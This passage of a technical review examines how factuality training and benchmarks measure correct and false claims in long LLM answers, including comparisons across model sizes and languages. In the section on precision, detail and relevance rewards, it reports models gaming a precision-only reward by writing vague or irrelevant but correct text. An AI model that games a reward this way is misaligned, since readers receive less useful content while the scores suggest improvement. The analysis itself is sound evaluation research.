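|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model with five examples | 53.1% | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Same, plus ordinary preference training | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, plus preferences for precision only | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

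The raw model was the most precise and the least informative. Ordinary training added 9.3 correct claims and 21.5 false ones to its biographies, so 30% of the added claims were correct. FLAME produced 6.5 fewer false claims and 1.3 more correct ones than ordinary training. By the formula above, 20% of its gain came from correct claims. The share was 14% on two other prompt sets, AlpacaFact and FAVA.

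FLAME seems to remove false claims mainly by writing less about obscure subjects. For the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew, the model with ordinary preference training wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME wrote a fairly short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of the well-known actor Ji Sung.

In *FactAlign*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained three small models, Gemma-2B, Llama-3 8B and Phi-3 Mini, with a signal that rewards the quantity of claims as well as their accuracy. An answer counts as a good example if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, so even one without errors needs more than 60 claims to pass. A second signal marks a sentence as good only if evidence supports all of its claims.

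Huang and Chen conclude that their method can make models provide more information without losing precision. But the published gain, which Amatya and colleagues give as 24.8 points, is in F1@100, a score that combines precision with quantity. When Amatya and colleagues tried to repeat the result, they measured a gain of 2.7 points for the released model and a loss of 2.6 points for one they trained themselves. They trained theirs without the general preference data, and Huang and Chen had also found no gain without that data.

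### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

A model rewarded only for precision can score well by writing one safe sentence or by being vague. In the invented biography of Marta Hollen, the claim that her flora appeared in 1904 is wrong, but "in the early twentieth century" would count as correct.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues added terms to discourage this. For an answer with *F* supported claims out of *T*, their reward is

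F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

where *J* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and of the judge's preference. The 1 added to *T* already works against very short answers.

Chen and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason by having it imitate the most precise of ten answers to each prompt. This step alone raised average precision from 45% to 56% but reduced correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. They then applied reinforcement learning with different versions of the reward.

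| Reward | Precision | Correct claims | False claims | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

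With the precision term alone, the answers kept as many correct claims, probably because of the added 1, but became less relevant. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and listed many correct facts about immigration law. The detail term encouraged more of this and produced the highest precision, with 38 correct claims per answer, yet the judge usually preferred the original model. A count of correct claims can therefore mislead as easily as precision.

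The judge term restored relevance with little downside, and Chen and colleagues chose the version that included it as their main model. It made 5.5 more correct claims and 11.3 fewer false ones per answer than the original, so about 23% of the gain came from correct claims.

The prompt sets behind that average gave very different results. The number of correct claims barely changed on LongFact (36.8 to 37.2) and FAVA (30.7 to 30.8), so almost all of the gain on those sets came from fewer false claims. On FACTORY's hardest prompts, the number of correct claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. But the judge preferred the new model's answers there only 47% of the time, so many of the additional claims may have been general background.

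This kind of training gives the model no documents to learn from, so additional correct claims have to come almost entirely from information the model already contains. Li and colleagues design their reward around that limit. For each question, they prepare a checklist of verified facts in advance, drawn from what the original model can already express. Answers that cover more of the checklist receive a higher reward, so training favors answers that include more of this information.

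### Leaving out doubtful claims

*Only Say What You Know* introduces a method whose training examples only remove content. It is called Calibration-Aware Generation, and it works in four steps:

1. A model reasons about a question and answers it.
2. VeriScore checks each step of the reasoning, and a program labels the step reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 removes or tones down the parts of the answer that depend on unreliable steps, without adding information.
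4. The model learns to produce the labels and the edited answer itself.

In a sample of 1,000 answers, the editing raised average precision from 68% to 80%.

The paper also derives how certain a model should be before it includes a claim. If a correct claim is worth *a* to the reader and a false one costs *b*, including a claim pays off when its probability of being correct is at least

b ÷ (a + b)

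If a false claim does as much harm as a correct one does good, a claim is worth including only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If a false claim does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 80%. Leaving out claims is therefore not a fault in itself, and a medical answer may need a higher threshold than a travel tip.

The table shows averages over five prompt sets, with recall capped at 100% for each answer, as in F1@K.

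| Model | Precision before and after | Recall before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1%, 64.1% | 75.0%, 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2%, 70.8% | 79.4%, 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7%, 72.5% | 79.9%, 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4%, 65.3% | 63.2%, 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9%, 70.4% | 67.7%, 79.0% |

Qwen3-14B appears to have lost almost no correct information, but its answers became 61% shorter. If the number of claims fell in proportion, each answer contained about 55% fewer correct claims. The cap on recall can hide such a loss, because an answer that drops from three times the expected number of correct claims to exactly that number still has 100% recall. The paper doesn't report the number of correct claims, so the size of the loss is unknown.

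Recall rose for both Llama models, so at least some of their answers gained correct claims. Perhaps their original answers often lacked detail. A further round of training, in which a larger model guides a smaller one, brought Qwen3-4B's recall back up to 73.1% and left its precision at 65.0%.

The paper also tested reinforcement learning with the kind of reward Chen and colleagues used. Llama-3.1-8B's recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%, while its precision stayed at 63%. Chen and colleagues had found a large gain in precision on a similar model, so the same type of reward can produce more facts in one setup and fewer errors in another.

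### Five methods under the same conditions

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five factuality methods, including FLAME, FactAlign and Chen and colleagues' reward. No method significantly improved precision over the original model, and all five reduced the number of correct claims in biographies. The model trained with FLAME made 1.4 fewer correct claims and 2.7 fewer false ones per biography. The experiments used less training than the original papers did, so they don't rule out larger gains.

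Amatya and colleagues also repeated the original FLAME experiment with a 70B model. Its biographies had a precision of 54%, compared with 48% in the original paper, but the judge preferred its general answers only 38% of the time, compared with 51%. Amatya and colleagues had to replace some unavailable components, including the judge, which may explain part of the difference.

Short questions can test whether training added knowledge. Partial training with the reward by Chen and colleagues mostly made the model more willing to guess on SimpleQA. It attempted 59% of the questions, up from 19%, and answered 5.2% of all questions correctly, up from 3.4%. Only about one in 22 of the additional attempts was correct.

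Factuality training improves precision mainly by removing false claims. In the best published results, the number of correct claims also rises, but training probably draws out facts already stored in the model rather than adding new ones.

### What a complete answer should contain

Counts of correct claims give equal credit for essential facts and trivia. Three benchmarks instead specify what an answer should contain.

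*Beyond Precision* takes its reference facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central the fact is to the subject. The ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to an importance score:

importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

Weighted recall is the total importance of the covered facts divided by the total importance of all reference facts. If three facts have importance scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 and an answer covers only the first, its plain recall is 33% and its weighted recall is 57%. The six models in the test covered the few most important facts better than the full list.

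The absolute scores are very low, and no model covered more than 11% of the reference facts for biographies. One reason may be that the instructions for extracting these facts call for something new or unusual and discourage general statements, so the list may leave out some basics that a biography normally starts with.

GAMUT, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, has 1,813 questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A typical question is what dish is shown, what goes into it and how to prepare it. Gemini 3.1 Pro researched each question on the web and drafted a list of requirements, which people then corrected. A requirement can be a single fact, enough examples from a longer list, or steps in the right order. Fixed rules turn the requirements into about 15 checks per question, in three levels of importance.

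A judge model decides whether an answer meets each check, partly meets it, misses it or contradicts it. If *M*, *P*, *S* and *C* are the numbers of checks with these verdicts, the score for each level is

(M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

GAMUT's overall score gives 60% of the weight to essential content, 30% to valuable additions and 10% to background. A contradiction lowers the score more than an omission, so a cautious answer scores higher than a confidently wrong one. False claims that don't concern any of the checks don't affect the score, so GAMUT can't replace a test of precision.

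*LongWeave* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the question of which facts matter by supplying them. A program generates a network of facts about a person, and the model has to include them all in a biography of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. A judge model then checks the text for each fact. Because the model is given every fact, the test measures coverage but not knowledge.

### Larger models

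The pattern across model sizes differs from the pattern with factuality training. The Llama-3.1 counts in this table are approximations calculated from the precision and average number of claims in *Beyond Precision*.

| Test | Models | Correct content | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Precision*, biographies | Llama-3.1 8B, 70B | 2.9, 5.3 claims | 34, 32 claims |
| *Beyond Precision*, LongFact | same | 11, 12 claims | 19, 23 claims |
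| *Beyond Precision*, LongForm | same | 4.2, 5.9 claims | 14, 15 claims |
| GAMUT | Qwen3-VL 8B, 235B | 27.3%, 39.4% of checks met | 11.5%, 8.7% contradicted |
| GAMUT | Llama 3.2 11B, 90B | 14.2%, 17.8% of checks met | 8.3%, 7.2% contradicted |

The larger model supplied more correct content in every comparison, while errors fell slightly or rose. *Beyond Precision* likewise reports that recall of reference facts rose from 5.0% to 9.9% on biographies and from 5.3% to 8.5% on LongForm, but only from 30.3% to 31.8% on LongFact.

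Alpaca, the clearest case in the 2023 comparison of twelve models, both gained correct claims and shed false ones as it grew. From 7B to 65B parameters, correct claims per biography rose from about 6.9 to 9.5, while false ones fell from 10.5 to 7.6. The biographies stayed about the same length, so correct claims replaced false ones roughly one for one.

Some of the additional content may come from better writing rather than greater knowledge. In LongWeave's biographies, every model was given all the facts, yet coverage rose from 61% for Llama-3.1-8B to 69% for the 70B version, and from 66% for Qwen2.5-3B to 84% for Qwen2.5-72B. Keeping track of so many facts is harder than writing an ordinary biography, so this ability probably matters less in short answers. Greater knowledge more likely explains most of the gain on obscure people, about whom smaller models can say little that is correct.

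### Newer releases

GAMUT includes several pairs of older and newer models. Its second version names the subject in the question and omits the photograph, so it tests knowledge separately from the ability to recognise the subject.

| Models | Checks met | Checks missed | Checks contradicted | Score with photo | Score with text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 52.1%, 55.2% | 30.5%, 29.2% | 5.9%, 4.1% | 51.8, 58.7 | 66.2, 73.7 |
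| Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 | 49.2%, 45.3% | 32.6%, 38.6% | 5.2%, 2.6% | 50.5, 53.1 | 62.1, 59.9 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 | 29.7%, 39.5% | 54.3%, 42.0% | 3.4%, 4.5% | 34.2, 42.6 | 56.5, 58.5 |

The change from the older model to the newer one differed in each pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave more of the expected content than its predecessor and contradicted less of it. Gemini may rank high partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the checks, although the models ranked in the same order when Claude was the judge.

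Claude Opus 4.8 halved Opus 4.6's share of contradictions but also met fewer checks. Its higher score depends on the heavy penalty for contradictions. If contradictions counted the same as omissions, Opus 4.8 would get about 52% of the available credit and Opus 4.6 about 56%, ignoring the levels of importance. With text only, Opus 4.8 scored lower even with the penalty.

GPT-5.4 supplied much more of the expected content than GPT-4o, along with slightly more contradictions. Most of its lead disappeared in the text version, so the lead probably came more from better recognition of photographs than from better knowledge.

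LongWeave shows no consistent difference between newer and older models of similar size. Qwen3-8B covered 77% of the supplied facts, compared with 73% for Qwen2.5-7B, but Qwen3-14B covered 79%, compared with 81% for Qwen2.5-14B.

In OpenAI's own counts, gpt-5-thinking made far fewer false claims per answer than o3 but also slightly fewer correct ones, which makes it another case of shedding. A model's release date therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether it improved by stating more correct facts, by leaving out more claims, or both.

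### Where only precision is public

Even without claim counts, a very large gain in precision must come mostly from fewer false claims. OpenAI's error rate for biographies fell from 24.2% with o3 to 3.7% with gpt-5-thinking. If o3 made 30 claims per biography, about 23 were correct and 7 were false. With the same number of false claims, gpt-5-thinking would have needed about 189 correct ones to reach 3.7%.

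The error rates don't show whether the number of correct claims rose or fell. At its error rate of 3.7%, gpt-5-thinking could have made 10 correct claims and about 0.4 false ones per biography, or 40 correct claims and about 1.5 false ones. Ten correct claims would be less than half as many as o3 made, while 40 would be almost twice as many.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 have the same gap, and readers can only estimate the number of claims per answer. The average numbers of correct and false claims per answer would show whether models state more correct facts or only fewer false ones. A checker already has to count both to calculate precision.

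## Factual precision in languages other than English

Nearly all the scores so far are for answers in English. A low score in another language is harder to interpret. In Bengali, for example, the model may have made more errors, the checker may have understood the text less well, or there may have been less Bengali evidence to search.

Five studies score long answers in several languages, and three of them use biographies. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) scores biographies of about 80 people who led their countries in 2015. In *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), native speakers checked the claims. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) covers 485 people with Wikipedia pages in all 19 languages it tests.

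The other two studies cover a wider range of subjects. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia articles. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about rivers, natural disasters and car models.

| Study | Languages | Models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | 9 | eight from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | English Wikipedia |
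| Vu and colleagues | Spanish, Arabic, Bengali | GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 | Wikipedia, whole internet |
| Chataigner and colleagues | 19 | Llama-3, Aya-23 and Qwen2, two sizes each | English and local Wikipedia |
| Obaid ul Islam and colleagues | 30 | 11 small open models | local Wikipedia |
| Braslavski and colleagues | English, Chinese | GPT-5, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia in the same language |

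### Scores by language

In the test with national leaders, GPT-4's factual precision was between 61% and 63% in English, Spanish, German, French and Swahili. It was 58% in Bengali, 52% in Arabic, and 49% in both Korean and Chinese. English answers contained the most correct claims.

The amount of available text doesn't explain this order, because Chinese scored lower than Swahili despite having far more text online. The five languages with the highest scores all use the Latin alphabet, so GPT-4 may sometimes have failed to recognise a leader's name in another script. Such failures could also explain why the standard deviation between biographies was 23 points in Chinese and 9 in English, since some Chinese biographies would have failed almost completely.

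Chataigner and colleagues grouped languages by their share of the text in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. They scored the answers in three ways. The table gives average precision over all six models, with the number of claims per answer in brackets.

| Language group | English prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, English Wikipedia | Local prompt, local Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
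| English | 73.7% (79) | 71.8% (82) | 70.3% (103) |
| High-resource, such as Spanish and Chinese | 70.2% (68) | 69.3% (73) | 58.5% (65) |
| Medium-resource, such as Persian and Hindi | 64.7% (54) | 61.3% (59) | 47.8% (49) |
| Low-resource, such as Tamil and Swahili | 56.9% (38) | 47.6% (34) | 44.4% (53) |

Precision was lower in languages with less available text under all three methods, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the method. For English, the last two columns should describe the same test, yet the number of claims rises from 82 to 103 between them, so claim counts are not comparable across columns.

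### Translating the answer first

One way to check a Bengali answer is to translate it into English and then check the translation against English Wikipedia with an English checker. Shafayat and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 as the translator and a small Mistral model as the judge.

To test the method, they had GPT-4 translate English biographies annotated by Min and colleagues into the other eight languages, then ran the originals and translations through their checker. The facts were the same in every language, so the scores should have been too. The checker scored the original English texts 1.4 points too high, the Bengali versions 2.7 points too low and the Chinese versions 4 points too low.

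Relative to English, the method therefore lowered Bengali's score by about 4 points and Chinese's by about 5. These reductions are enough to explain all of GPT-4's 3-point gap between English and Bengali, but less than half of its 13-point gap between English and Chinese. The corrections are rough because the English check used only 44 biographies, so each average has a margin of error of about 4 points. Text translated from English may also be easier to translate back than text a model wrote in Chinese.

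The choice of translator affects the score. With Google Translate, the Chinese score was almost 9 points too low. Google Translate also sometimes changed a person's gender partway through a biography, which can turn correct claims into false ones.

Vu and colleagues found that translation helps weak judge models more than strong ones. It made GPT-3.5 and Mistral more accurate in Arabic and Bengali, but made GPT-4 less accurate on Gemini's biographies in all three languages. Much of the benefit in Bengali came from better search. When Gemini judged its own biographies, translating before the search raised accuracy from 72% to 80%, while translating after the search lowered it to 70%.

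### Checking in the original language

The alternative is to do every step in the language of the answer: splitting it into claims, searching for evidence and judging each claim. This avoids translation errors, but each step tends to work less well in languages with less training text.

When GPT-3.5 split the text into claims, it made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. In Bengali it often added information that wasn't in the sentence, which it never did in Spanish. GPT-4 made 0.08 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.14 in Bengali. A small Gemma model that Vu and colleagues trained for the task did about equally well in all three languages, so training can remove this gap.

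Search was also worse in Bengali than in English. Vu and colleagues tested a multilingual search program on translated copies of the same claims and pages. It returned the most relevant passage among its top five results 86% of the time in English and 52% in Bengali.

Gemini Pro was too strict as a judge, while GPT-4 was too lenient because it relied on its own memory as well as the passages. In 100 of 180 disagreements with the annotators, GPT-4's verdict was correct according to other sources, although the Wikipedia page didn't support it.

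The checker can also mix languages. When Chataigner and colleagues had Mistral split non-English answers into claims, it usually translated the claims into English without being told to. The judge then had to compare English claims with evidence in another language.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* compares the two approaches in Greek and Romanian using deliberately corrupted evidence, but it tests claim checking rather than the precision of long answers.

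### One biography, three scores

Suppose a model writes the invented biography of Marta Hollen in Bengali, with the same ten claims as before. The English article supports eight of them, for a precision of 80%. A short Bengali article says only that Hollen was a Norwegian botanist who was born in Bergen in 1871 and died in 1938. It supports five of the claims, so precision drops to 50%. A Norwegian article might support the same eight claims as the English one and also mention that Hollen left her plants to the museum, which would raise precision to 90%.

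Chataigner and colleagues found a similar drop. Answers in medium-resource languages scored 61.3% against English Wikipedia and 47.8% against local Wikipedia. But the splitting and judging of claims changed along with the source, so thin articles may explain only part of the difference.

Vu and colleagues isolated the effect of the source by having native speakers label claims from 32 biographies per language twice, once using a single local Wikipedia page and once using the whole internet. Dividing the Wikipedia score by the internet score approximates the share of true claims that the page confirms, assuming the page supports no false ones.

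| Biographies | Precision, local page | Precision, internet | True claims the page confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 88.4% | 97.3% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 81.9% | 90.5% | 90% |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 61.2% | 97.5% | 63% |
| Gemini Pro, Spanish | 75.3% | 82.9% | 91% |
| Gemini Pro, Arabic | 60.9% | 69.2% | 88% |
| Gemini Pro, Bengali | 57.8% | 82.0% | 70% |

GPT-4's 27-point gap between Spanish and Bengali disappears when annotators can use the whole internet. Even a biography without errors would probably score only 60% to 70% if checked against a single Bengali page. Annotators could confirm almost as many true claims from Arabic pages as from Spanish ones, so the Arabic gap probably reflects more errors by both models. However, the biographies covered different people in each language, and the Arabic set may have been harder.

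Other evidence also points to uneven coverage. *Locating information gaps and narrative inconsistencies* (2024) found large differences in the facts that Wikipedia's language editions include, and Russian Wikipedia was more likely to highlight negative facts about a person. Even among people with unusually long pages in each language, Shafayat and colleagues found that the Spanish articles were only about half as long as the English ones, and the Swahili articles about a sixth as long. The error in the score was larger for shorter articles. Combining several European editions brought it close to zero.

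Annotators judged claims about well-known local people more accurately with Spanish or Arabic Wikipedia than with English Wikipedia. For Bengali, English Wikipedia was better even for local people, though it covered them less well than international figures.

Web search fills many of the gaps in Wikipedia's coverage. With Gemini as the judge, the score for GPT-4's Bengali biographies rose from 53% with Wikipedia passages to 88% with Google, much closer to the annotators' 97.5%. But in GPT-4's Arabic biographies, the checker also accepted more of the false claims, 63% with Google compared with 21% with Wikipedia.

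### Separating knowledge, content and checking

Measured factual precision can differ between languages because the model has less factual knowledge in one language, writes fewer or vaguer claims in it, or is graded by a less accurate checker. No study measures all three causes together, but several comparisons isolate one of them.

The three scoring methods of Chataigner and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of the gap with English comes from the checker. This table shows how far each group scored below English when the prompts were in the local language.

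| Language group | Gap with local Wikipedia | Gap with English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 11.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Medium-resource | 22.5 points | 10.5 points |
| Low-resource | 25.9 points | 24.2 points |

Translating the answers and checking them against English Wikipedia removes most of the gap for high-resource languages but almost none of it for low-resource ones, so the models probably did write less accurately in low-resource languages. Translation errors could account for some of the remaining gap.

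The same study shows that a model may fail to use facts it has learned. Precision was 56.9% when English prompts asked for an answer in a low-resource language, and 47.6% when the prompts were in that language. Both conditions used the same people, models and evidence. However, Chataigner and colleagues discarded answers in the wrong language, and English prompts produced more of those, so the two averages cover somewhat different answers.

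The amount of content differs more clearly between languages. GPT-4 made about 81 claims per biography in Spanish, 62 in Arabic and 46 in Bengali. Even if 97% of its claims were correct in both Spanish and Bengali, a Spanish reader would get about 79 correct claims and a Bengali reader about 45.

Vagueness is hard to detect from a precision score, because a vague claim counts as much as a specific one. If a model writes less specifically in Swahili than in English, its precision could be the same in both languages even though its Swahili text tells the reader less.

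GPT-4 also handled unfamiliar people differently in Spanish and Bengali. It declined 27 of 100 Spanish prompts and wrote one irrelevant biography, but it declined only 3 of 100 Bengali prompts and wrote 29 irrelevant biographies. Vu and colleagues excluded both the refusals and the irrelevant biographies from their scores. Counting each irrelevant biography as zero would lower GPT-4's precision against one local page from 72% to 50% in Bengali, but only from 83% to 82% in Spanish.

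In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave each model a text that contained the answer, so the models did not need to recall facts. Their classifier still flagged unsupported content in 26% of Qwen3-14B's Icelandic answers, compared with 2% of its English ones. This suggests that weaker language skills can cause errors even when the facts are available. But the classifier was trained on artificial errors, and they warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less training text.

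### GPT-5 in English and Chinese

The newest of the five studies shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Braslavski and colleagues grouped subjects into three levels of popularity and checked GPT-5's answers against each subject's Wikipedia page in the same language.

| Subjects | English, popular to obscure | Chinese, popular to obscure | Claims per answer, English and Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
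| Rivers | 74%, 63%, 50% | 50%, 39%, 35% | 28, 24 |
| Disasters | 88%, 85%, 63% | 45%, 47%, 39% | 25, 22 |
| Car models | 77%, 72%, 63% | 45%, 41%, 40% | 27, 26 |

GPT-5 made nearly as many claims in Chinese as in English, so the amount of content explains little of the gap. Missing knowledge probably does not explain the whole gap either. If GPT-5 knew less in Chinese, it should still have scored much higher on famous disasters than on obscure ones, as it did in English. But its Chinese scores were low at every level of fame, as they would be if the checker rejected many correct claims.

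When Braslavski and colleagues gave the checker additional Wikipedia pages, GPT-5's overall score for Chinese answers about disasters fell from 40% to 18%. The extra pages can't have made true claims false, so they must have displaced useful passages or led the judge to make errors.

Braslavski and colleagues also translated human-labelled English claims and their evidence into Chinese. The Chinese checker gave a precision of 53.9%, compared with 61.7% from the human labels. This 7.8-point error is much smaller than GPT-5's gap, but the test used translated English pages, so it doesn't measure the effect of less detailed Chinese articles. The English scores also came from a different judge model.

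### A study that found no gap

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no relationship between a language's error rate and the amount of text available in it. Averaged over the models, the rate was lowest in Sindhi (5.8%), whose Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles, and highest in Hebrew (16.8%). The models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, and these answers contained more errors in total but not a higher rate of errors.

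Their error rate is the share of tokens that are wrong, rather than the share of claims. A detector reads the answer with the relevant Wikipedia article and marks the wrong tokens. The researchers then correct the count for the detector's mistakes:

error rate = (precision of the detector × marked tokens) ÷ (recall of the detector × all tokens)

Here precision is the share of marked tokens that are really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong tokens that the detector marks.

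The choice of questions may explain much of the difference from the other studies. Every question came from a local article of at least 2,000 characters that contained the answer, so sparse articles lowered the scores less. The subjects also varied by language, and the Sindhi questions may have been easier.

The correction probably makes languages look more alike than they are. The researchers measured the detector's precision on texts into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. Precision would be lower on more accurate texts, where false alarms make up a larger share of the errors flagged. Using the measured precision therefore overstates the error rate most, in relative terms, for the languages in which the models made the fewest errors.

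### Results by region

The subject's home region seems to affect precision less than the language of the answer does. In six of nine languages, GPT-4 was most precise about leaders from the Americas, a group that Shafayat and colleagues defined to include Australia and New Zealand. In English, precision was 63% for that group and 61% for African, Asian and European leaders. In Swahili, it was highest for African leaders, at 64%, and lowest for Asian leaders, at 59%.

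With about 20 leaders per region, a difference of 5 points in English could be due to chance, as could a difference of about 14 points in Chinese, where scores varied more. The higher scores for the Americas across languages are some evidence of a regional effect, but the same 20 leaders appear in every language, so the pattern may reflect those particular people.

GPT-5's results show no consistent regional pattern either. In English, it was more precise about American rivers (62%) than European ones (45%), but less precise about American disasters (66%) than European ones (74%). Its Chinese answers weren't consistently better on subjects from Asia and Oceania. Differences between countries within a region could still be large.

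### Newer models

Shafayat and colleagues also tested several OpenAI models with the same checker, which allows a comparison across generations. The table includes Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early 2024.

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57% | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Spanish | 57% | 63% | 59% | 70% |
| German | 57% | 63% | 60% | 66% |
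| French | 59% | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Swahili | 59% | 62% | 65% | 62% |
| Chinese | 40% | 49% | 53% | 43% |
| Korean | 18% | 48% | 52% | 45% |
| Arabic | 24% | 53% | 51% | 45% |
| Bengali | 12% | 58% | 58% | 36% |

The average gap between English and the four weakest languages (Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Bengali) fell from about 34 points with GPT-3.5 to 10 with GPT-4 Turbo and 5 with GPT-4o. The first drop came from a large improvement in those four languages. Most of the second came from a 4-point fall in the English score, while the four languages gained 1.5 points on average.

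Claude 3 Opus had the highest English score of the four models and a gap of about 28 points between languages, so a newer or more capable model doesn't necessarily perform more evenly across languages. The comparison doesn't include claim counts, and Shafayat and colleagues note that answer length varied greatly between models and languages.

No comparable test of several generations after GPT-4o seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the gap has continued to narrow. The GPT-5 study used different subjects, different judges and Chinese Wikipedia instead of English Wikipedia, so GPT-5's gap of 17 to 26 points between English and Chinese doesn't show that the gap has widened since GPT-4o, when it was 5 points.

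Tests with short answers can't fill this gap in the evidence. *PolyFact* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions about the same facts in 12 languages, and treats the option with the highest average probability per token as the model's answer. This is a good way to test whether a model can access a fact in each language, because the facts are identical and nobody has to search for evidence.

Because the model never writes an answer, the test can't show whether it would mention the fact in a biography, surround it with false details or describe the wrong person. Even short questions with free-form answers can't show whether the model would include fewer or safer facts in a long answer in Bengali than in one in English.
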